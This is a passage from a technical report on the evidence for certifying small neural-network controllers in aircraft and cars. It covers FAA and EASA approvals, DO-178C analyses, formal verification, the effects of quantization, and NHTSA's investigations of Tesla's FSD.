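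Kushner and colleagues propose special hardware for their variable-precision arithmetic, with triplication of the leading digits built in. Their 2026 design uses a systolic array, a grid of small calculating units that pass numbers to their neighbours. The hardware is unfinished, so its power use and chip area are unknown.

The unpredictable running time of this arithmetic may be less of a problem for small controllers than the image-classifier results suggest. In convolutional layers with ReLU, no comparison needed more than two blocks of digits. The comparisons that needed over a thousand blocks were in layers that pick the largest of several values, and most small controllers have no such layers. But choosing the lowest of five ACAS Xu scores requires the same kind of comparison, and a tie could make the program miss its deadline unless the designers limit the number of digits.

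## Evidence from aviation

Neural networks have controlled real aircraft since the 2000s, and the FAA has agreed with one company on how to show that a small network complies with the agency's rules. As of early December 2026, however, no public report showed that an authority had approved an airborne product containing a learned function. The other evidence comes from flight tests and studies in which researchers worked through certification objectives without applying for approval.

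### Flight tests

NASA flew an early neural flight controller on a modified F-15 with a pilot on board. The network adjusted its weights during flight to correct the conventional controller's model of the aircraft. In 2007, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported on flights with a simulated jammed stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces. With the network adapting, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll because the pilots' own corrections made the motion worse.

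*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites the F-15 flights as an example of neural control but excludes networks that learn in flight from its analysis. EASA and the FAA also exclude such networks from first approvals. The F-15 flights are therefore a weak precedent for the controllers engineers now want to certify, whose weights are fixed before take-off.

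Recent drone controllers are fixed in the same way, and some are very small. In 2025, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno published RAPTOR, a quadcopter controller with 2,084 parameters, less than a sixth as many as an ACAS Xu network. They trained one controller for each of 1,000 simulated quadcopters, then trained a single network to imitate them all. It flew ten real quadcopters, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining.

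RAPTOR's parameters take 8.3 KB as 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the controller fits without quantization on an STM32F405, the chip in one of the test aircraft. At the cycle counts assumed for ACAS Xu in the previous section, one run would take 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. Proving properties would be harder than its size and speed suggest, because RAPTOR stores values from one run to the next and uses them to adapt to the aircraft. A property would have to cover every combination of stored values as well as the sensor readings.

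A team from Delft University of Technology used a small network to win a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 against other autonomous drones and human champions. The network runs on the flight controller and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, while a separate vision system locates the gates. PX4, an open-source autopilot, now includes a module that runs a trained network on the flight controller's microcontroller in place of the usual chain of control loops. The module is marked experimental in PX4's documentation. The evidence for these drone systems comes from simulation and flight, and includes no proofs about the networks.

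On crewed aircraft, a safety pilot can take over from the learned controller. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a flying test bed, made 21 test flights with machine-learning agents between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Even 21 flights without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the agents fail on fewer than about one flight in seven. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests, so no single version flew on all 21 flights.

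*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a Collins demonstration in which a monitor supervised a neural network, much as in the Simplex architecture. A test aircraft received the position of a second aircraft. After an alert, a neural planner and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around the second aircraft. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether they would stay safely apart, and selected a plan.

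The demonstration cases included several encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and a network that the team had deliberately made defective. The test with the defective network provides the most useful safety evidence, because the monitor matters only when the network is wrong. However, the test covered only selected encounters, and the monitor can check a plan only as far ahead as it predicts.

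Two other projects have less to do with small controllers. Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, uses machine learning in its autonomy system for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. According to Autonomy Global, a company engineer told a panel that a Joby aircraft had stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports flights with two cockpit algorithms intended for a version of the Rafale due in the 2030s.

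### Approvals

The nearest thing to an approval is the FAA's agreement with Collins on its Recommended Cruise Level function, the DAL D network that suggests altitudes to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins submitted a white paper that included test results for accuracy and reliability. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA then approved an Issue Paper (project number SP06883WI-Q) on how to show compliance under several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment.

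Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to show that existing processes can certify such algorithms. Ford, who worked on the project at Collins, told the same panel that more than a year of work with the FAA "proved it could be done". The Issue Paper shows only that the FAA has accepted a method. An applicant must still carry it out on a product and get that product approved. Collins may have done so, but no public report shows it.

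Forecasts of approval have been too optimistic so far. The Swiss company Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne developed PilotEye, which uses a camera and a neural network to spot other aircraft for the pilot. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI applications by the end of 2025. No announcement of either had appeared by early December 2026.

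Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in entertainment systems. Ryan's account of EASA's AI conference in September 2026 describes unfinished rules and ten demonstration systems picked from 50 entries, and mentions no approved airborne function. A month later, in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (2026), Neophytides and a researcher at Boeing in Spain still listed barriers to operational use. They argued that AI systems need representative data, a measure of uncertainty, human oversight and a deterministic fallback as well as good technical performance.

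### The Level D argument

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel reviewed each DO-178C objective for Level D. By their tables, 13 of the 26 objectives concern developing and checking the software. The others cover planning, records, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority, where a neural network changes little. The objectives least suited to neural networks do not apply at Level D. The researchers concluded that an applicant can meet every applicable objective, provided that the network is frozen and ordinary written requirements state what it must do.

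DO-178C allows a program to read its settings, such as a network's weights, from a separate file that engineers can change without rebuilding the software. The applicant must then verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. The researchers judged this impossible for large networks and ruled out such files. It is feasible for a network with five coarsely rounded inputs, because engineers can run the network on every possible input, so they could store its weights this way.

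Their analysis is an argument on paper, and no authority has ruled on it, although the cruise-level agreement points the same way.

### A runway-sign classifier at Level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) worked through the Level C objectives with a prototype that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. Their Level D example was an earlier version that only informed the pilot. The Level C version could warn the crew or trigger the brakes if the aircraft were about to pass a holding position without clearance.

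The system's main safety measure is redundancy. Two different image networks detect signs in parallel, and a monitor passes on the result only if both detect the same sign in roughly the same place. Different people built the two networks, one in MATLAB and the other in Python, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. The researchers argue that this redundancy lets the whole system reach Level C assurance while each network needs only Level D.

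They analysed the 23 objectives from DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development that Level C adds and that neural networks affect.

| Outcome | Objectives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Reviews of the written requirements; tests of the trained networks; checks that the test images cover the requirements |
| Tested only on the trained networks | 4 | Tests that should have run on the executable code |
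| Argued from the redundant design | 4 | Replaces tracing to requirements and two kinds of test coverage |
| Not carried out | 1 | Analysis of how software components exchange data and control |

The paper counts five objectives as justified by the redundant design, but its table assigns the fifth to conventional methods and leaves that work out of the study.

The argument from redundancy depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the study did not measure. The monitor treats two boxes around a sign as matching if their overlap is at least 32% of the area they cover together. The researchers chose this threshold to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. On the distribution they fitted to their test data, about 2% of pairs fall below the threshold. A stricter threshold would block more outputs, but the study does not show how many errors it would catch.

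The two networks may also fail under the same conditions. Both learned from simulated images, and the data followed a single list of required conditions, so a condition missing from the list could be missing from both networks' training. Snow was on the list, but only 48 of the 552 images in the traceability table showed it.

EASA may not accept the lower level for each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency does not lower a network's level simply because the network is part of a larger system, and the FAA did not do so for the cruise-level network. Two independent channels with a monitor are a stronger argument for a lower level, and aviation engineers have long used them for conventional equipment. An authority would have to decide whether the argument holds for two networks trained on similar data.

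### Studies that used proofs

The 2023 joint project between EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates remaining bearing life. EASA reports that formal and statistical methods gave concrete evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It says the main open problem is the size of network that the tools can handle. Because maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, the project did not have to show that the network could run fast enough on an aircraft's computer.

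*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a way for Collins to prove a limit on a neural network's error on new inputs, which is usually estimated statistically. The method suits networks that imitate a known function of a few bounded inputs. It divides the input range into regions and uses a verifier to check that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. Where the check fails, the method generates more data and splits the region.

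Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft's best cruise altitude falls steadily as its weight increases. The exact algorithm gives 37,000 feet at 60 tonnes and 36,800 feet at 61 tonnes, so every correct answer between those weights lies between those altitudes. If a verifier proves that the network's output stays between 36,700 and 37,100 feet over the same range of weights, the error cannot exceed 300 feet. If the limit were 200 feet, the check would fail, and the method would run the exact algorithm at 60.5 tonnes and check each half separately. The proof depends on knowing that the altitude falls steadily, because without some such fact about the function, the exact values at the two weights would not limit the correct answers between them.

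Clavière reports that the method worked on a real avionics function. Of the results in this group, this is the most promising for small controllers because it replaces a statistical claim about new inputs with a proof, and EASA asks for a numerical bound of this kind in its objective LM-04.

Verification has also exposed faults. In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used the verifier Venus to find the conditions under which each of two Boeing neural network systems was safe, or to produce counterexamples. Cofer describes a later check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The check showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

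Cofer argues that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could eventually serve functions up to DAL A, if applicants rule out unintended behaviour by proof or extremely dense testing. The size of these networks makes that plausible, but regulators are more cautious. *DEM* (2024), a proposal for checking a classifier's outputs, noted that published work on certification had discussed Levels D and C, but none had reached Level A.

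Two further studies set out what an applicant would have to argue. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) considers neural controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's current airworthiness criteria. It builds an assurance argument around a run-time filter that keeps the controller's commands safe. In 2024, NASA listed relevant evidence for networks trained offline but made only preliminary suggestions for a certification process. The list does not specify how much evidence is enough, which an applicant needs to know before starting.

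### Conversion to the target

The table compares what these projects did about the step from the trained network to the one that runs on board.

| Project | Form of the network examined | Check after conversion | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway-sign classifier | Trained models in MATLAB and Python | None | None |
| EASA and Collins, bearing life | Trained model | None reported | None reported |
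| Collins cruise level | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| RAPTOR | Program on the flight controllers | Flight tests | No comparison of outputs in the main results |
| Helicopter weight estimator | C code on an NXP T1042 | Comparison on 4,288 samples | At most 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The weight estimator in the last row is the one that Valot and colleagues used to test their error budget.

In the runway-sign study, Dmitriev and colleagues tested the trained models but did not run them on the target hardware. They considered that step ordinary software work already covered by DO-178C, and recommended back-to-back tests on the target for later. That assumption is the weakest in the study, because one of the two networks is built on ResNet-50, the image classifier that gave Rane different answers after 8-bit quantization. Such changes could alter how often the two networks agree, and therefore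 both the availability figure and the safety argument.

The problem is smaller at Level D because the required tests run on the executable code. They would therefore test the compressed network, though an applicant would not have to show that it matches the trained network.

Industry knows about the risk, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the training computer and the avionics can cause subtle discrepancies. Cofer's outline of the draft joint standard includes a final step in which engineers recheck requirements, performance and robustness on the integrated model, including tests on the target hardware. The drone projects skip the comparison, but their flights test the deployed network directly. Those flights cover few situations and prove nothing about the rest.

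None of these projects reports verifying a trained network and then verifying its converted version. Extending a proof to the converted version looks manageable for a function with a few inputs. In the cruise-altitude example, the proven error limit is 300 feet. If a quantization error bound showed that the integer version always stays within 20 feet of the real-valued network, the limit for the integer version would be 320 feet. Bit-exact tests on the processor could then check that the code on the aircraft matches the integer version.

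## Evidence from road vehicles

Neural networks reached production cars well before aviation authorities began writing guidance on them. The 2005 Aston Martin DB9 used one to detect engine misfires, and millions of cars now use much larger networks to steer and brake under a driver's supervision. Neural networks have therefore been used far more on the road than in flight, but car makers publish little of the evidence from that use.

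### Engine misfires

A misfire happens when the fuel in a cylinder fails to burn. Unburnt fuel can overheat and melt the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust, so emissions rules require cars to detect misfires. The usual sign is a brief change in the speed of the crankshaft, the shaft that the pistons turn. This change is hard to detect in engines with many cylinders. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, a twelve-cylinder engine fires 600 times a second, which leaves 1.7 milliseconds to decide whether each firing was a misfire.

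In *Aston Martin DB9 is High-Tech Under the Hood* (Thomas, 2004), Ford research manager Craig Stephens said that conventional computing could not meet the detection rules on the car's V-12. According to Ford, the company put a neural network on a separate chip that cost about $5 and hoped to move it into the main control module later.

The engineers drove a car in many conditions, forced it to misfire and trained the network on the recordings. They held back about 30% of the data for a first test and used recordings from a different vehicle for the final test. They counted false alarms and missed misfires, and considered false alarms more serious because they send customers to a garage for no reason. When the number of detected misfires reaches a threshold, the system turns on the warning light and shuts down the misfiring cylinder.

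The threshold lets the system tolerate isolated errors. Suppose the network wrongly reports a misfire once in 1,000 firings, and the threshold is 20 misfires in 1,200 firings, or two seconds at full speed. The network would average 1.2 false reports in that time and would almost never reach 20 if its errors were independent. But a rough road also disturbs the crankshaft and could cause many false reports at once. Similarly, a few answers changed by compression would do no harm, but a cluster of them in one driving condition could shut down a healthy cylinder.

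Testing on a second vehicle was good practice, but one car cannot represent the variation in manufacture and wear across a fleet. Ford reported that the system met misfire regulations worldwide, but did not give error rates, network size or number format, or state whether the final test ran on the chip or in simulation. The network had no ASIL because ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, was not published until 2011. The safety argument would have been easy to make because the likely harm was a damaged converter or the loss of one cylinder in twelve.

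Other engineers also used dedicated hardware to detect misfires. *Detection of Engine Misfire Events using an Artificial Neural Network* (2004) describes a circuit that computes the network in parallel and adds very little work for the main engine processor. *Misfire Detection Including Confidence Indicators Using a Hardware Neural Network* (2006) adds a measure of confidence to each decision. This measure is useful with a compressed network because compression mostly changes decisions that were already doubtful.

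### Estimates in place of sensors

A small network can also estimate a quantity that would otherwise need a physical sensor, or that no sensor can measure directly. Battery charge is a common example, and estimating it can require precise inputs. In lithium iron phosphate cells, the voltage hardly changes over most of the charge range. Suppose it rises by 40 millivolts between 30% and 90% charge. An 8-bit input that covers 2.5 to 3.65 volts has steps of 4.5 millivolts, each worth about seven percentage points of charge. A 16-bit input has steps worth about 0.03 points, which is smaller than the error of any realistic sensor. An estimator that also tracks the current depends less on the voltage, but 8-bit rounding can then stop its stored value from changing.

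The assurance level depends on what the car does with the estimate. An error in the range display could leave a driver stranded, while an error in the charging control could overcharge a cell and start a fire. Engineers can guard against the charging error with a conventional circuit that stops charging at a fixed cell voltage or temperature. This circuit works like the monitor of a fallback controller, and engineers can assign it the strictest requirements as long as it does not depend on the network.

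### Camera networks on car computers

Networks that interpret camera images are much larger than the controllers in earlier sections. Rane's and Shin's tests on image classifiers showed that converting a network to 8 bits can change some of its answers with little effect on average accuracy, and that the answers can also differ between chips.

A car's camera records many images a second, so one wrong answer may matter little unless the next ones are wrong too. The compressed network's answers differ from the original's mostly on images where two scores are nearly equal. A half-hidden pedestrian may remain such a case for many frames in a row, and the compressed network could be wrong in all of them. Engineers should therefore compare the two networks on video sequences as well as on separate images.

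Even rounding the final output can matter for steering. Suppose a network gives the front-wheel angle as an 8-bit number between −35 and 35 degrees, a range wide enough for parking. One step is 0.27 degrees, so rounding can cause an error of up to 0.14 degrees. At 30 metres per second, that error would move a car with 2.8 metres between its axles about 0.4 metres sideways in the first second if nothing corrected it. The network would normally correct it on later runs, but the car might weave. Limiting the range to 10 degrees either side at high speed would reduce the drift to 0.11 metres, and a 16-bit output would make it negligible.

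Car suppliers know that a deployed network can differ from the verified one. Szász's slides on this problem carry the copyright of Continental, a German car-parts maker, but contain no measurements from a vehicle.

Verifiers can handle some simplified vision tasks. The 2026 verification competition included an object detector with a much smaller network than the original and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires that at least one of the detector's boxes still detects the object with enough confidence when the pixels change slightly. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances. As they describe it, the property does not limit how far the box may move, which matters if a car uses the box to estimate distance.

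### Binary traffic-sign networks

The same competition includes three networks that classify German road signs into 43 types. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed them because binary networks suit the limited computing power and energy available in a car. The table shows their size and accuracy. The memory figures assume one bit for each binary weight and 32 bits for every other parameter.

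| Image size (pixels) | Binary weights | Other parameters | Memory | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 231 KB | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 116 KB | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 126 KB | 81.54% | – | – |

With binary weights, all three networks would fit together in the STM32F405's 1 MB of flash memory, whereas the largest alone would take 7.1 MB if its weights were stored as 32-bit numbers. Accuracy is 7 to 15 points lower on Belgian and Chinese signs than on German ones, even though the researchers kept only the sign types that also appear in the German set. The competition report gives no accuracy for a full-precision version of these networks, so the loss of accuracy from using binary weights is unknown.

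For each network, the researchers picked three test images at random and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels. The tools had eight minutes for each of the 45 resulting queries to determine whether the network's answer could change. α,β-CROWN settled 36 queries, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. Every settled query ended in a counterexample, so no tool proved any network robust on any image. The 36 counterexamples must cover at least eight of the nine images, since each image has only five queries.

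A search program found these worst-case changes, so they do not show how often ordinary camera noise would cause a wrong answer. The lack of proofs is a bigger problem for an applicant who needs positive evidence.

Binary networks are hard to verify because of their activation function. Most layers replace each weighted sum with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. If a slight change to the pixels can move a sum from −0.01 to 0.01, the output jumps from −1 to 1, whereas a ReLU's output would change by only 0.01. The verifier has to allow for both −1 and 1, and after several layers its bounds may cover every possible answer. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) also points to the combination of many parameters, large inputs, 43 classes and the absence of zero weights, since zero weights would simplify the calculation. It notes that few verification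 methods handle binary networks.

Small car controllers are much easier to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every one of the competition's adaptive cruise control properties, most of them by proof.

### Tesla's reduced driving software

The largest public example of a compressed driving system is Tesla's FSD v14 Lite. FSD, or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Tesla built about 4 million cars with an older computer, Hardware 3, which has roughly one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars* reports that Tesla began sending v14 Lite to these cars in mid-2026, after leaving them on older software for more than a year.

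Tesla's release notes describe the method as distillation, in which the older computer's network learned to handle situations using the newer version as a guide. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company had adapted the behaviour to the older cars' cameras as well as their computer. The reduced network therefore has different weights and receives different images, so test results for the full version do not carry over. Elluswamy promised "significantly improved safety", but the announcement and release notes that Electrek quotes contain no figures for this, no network size, no rate of disagreement with the full version and no verification results.

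Reports from owners cannot fill this gap. *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) describes a car that drove over a log at 32 miles per hour. Without a test of the full version in the same place, we cannot tell whether distillation caused the failure.

Other owners reported overheating, and complaints rose in the two weeks after the wider release on 21 July, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cites Electrek (*特斯拉FSD升级引HW3电脑过热故障，400万车主存隐患*, 2026). An alert appears when the computer's circuit board passes 90°C, and FSD can switch off until it cools. Tesla has not confirmed a link between the update and the overheating. The fault existed before the update and often comes from low coolant, trapped air or a blocked radiator, but a heavier network could still make a weak cooling system fail sooner. A network that meets its time limit on a cool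 board may miss it on a hot one if the processor slows down to protect itself, so engineers should include temperature in their timing tests.

### Evidence before and after release

Aviation authorities examine the evidence for a function before it enters service. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards.

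| | Aircraft | Cars in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before service | The authority approves the equipment and the evidence for it | The maker certifies its own vehicle |
| Main evidence for a learned function | Requirements, tests, analysis and agreed extra evidence | The maker's own tests, simulation and road driving |
| Change to the network | The applicant assesses which evidence it must renew | The maker can send an update to the whole fleet |
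| After a failure | The authority can order repairs or ground the aircraft | NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall |

An outside review of a car may not start until the car enters commercial service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the Cybercab, a Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and the agency opened an audit of its certification the same day. The audit covers the process and data behind the certification, including Tesla's decisions that some standards do not apply to the car.

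Relying on road experience has a statistical advantage. Showing with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 500 miles a day would need 16 years to cover that distance. If a tenth of the 4 million older Teslas drove 20 miles a day with FSD engaged, they would cover it in about five weeks.

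Fleet data has three weaknesses. Collecting it puts the public at risk. Supervising drivers correct some errors, so it measures the car and driver together. An update that replaces the network restarts the mileage count, because the earlier miles were driven with different weights. Offline comparisons and proofs can catch some failures before release, so fleet data should supplement them, not replace them.

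European rules are closer to aviation practice. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026 under a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. However, Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outside researchers therefore cannot check what evidence the approval required.

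### What the investigations found

The most detailed public findings concern Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and published its conclusions in March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. It identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies on cameras alone, and a separate function is supposed to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade the images and then warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this function either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

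The detection function acts as a monitor and the driver acts as the fallback controller, but the driver needs time to take over. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 110 metres to stop if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, while a warning one second before impact leaves only 30 metres.

Tesla's correction shows the limits of fixing problems by update. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began to develop an improved detection function the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or to which cars. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused crashes to be under-reported, which would make any crash rate calculated from the fleet too low.

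NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). It was the third investigation of FSD open at the time, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Another began in October 2025 after reports that FSD ran red lights and entered oncoming lanes, and covers about 2.88 million cars (新浪网, *288万辆特斯拉被调查*, 2026).

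These findings concern large networks and missing warnings, and NHTSA does not attribute any of the visibility crashes to quantization or distillation. The findings still matter for small controllers because a conventional safety function around a network can also fail, and engineers have to test that function in the conditions where the network is weakest.

### Missing information in crash reports

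Popa describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but redacted the crash descriptions, software version and operating area as confidential business information. Both crashes happened before v14 Lite existed, so they are not evidence about it. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported those crashes from similarly redacted records. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and the missing descriptions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it did.

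The redacted software version matters most for compressed networks. If it were public, researchers who also had data on the miles driven with each version could compare crash rates before and after a change such as v14 Lite. The reporting form already has a field for it, so manufacturers would not need to collect anything new.
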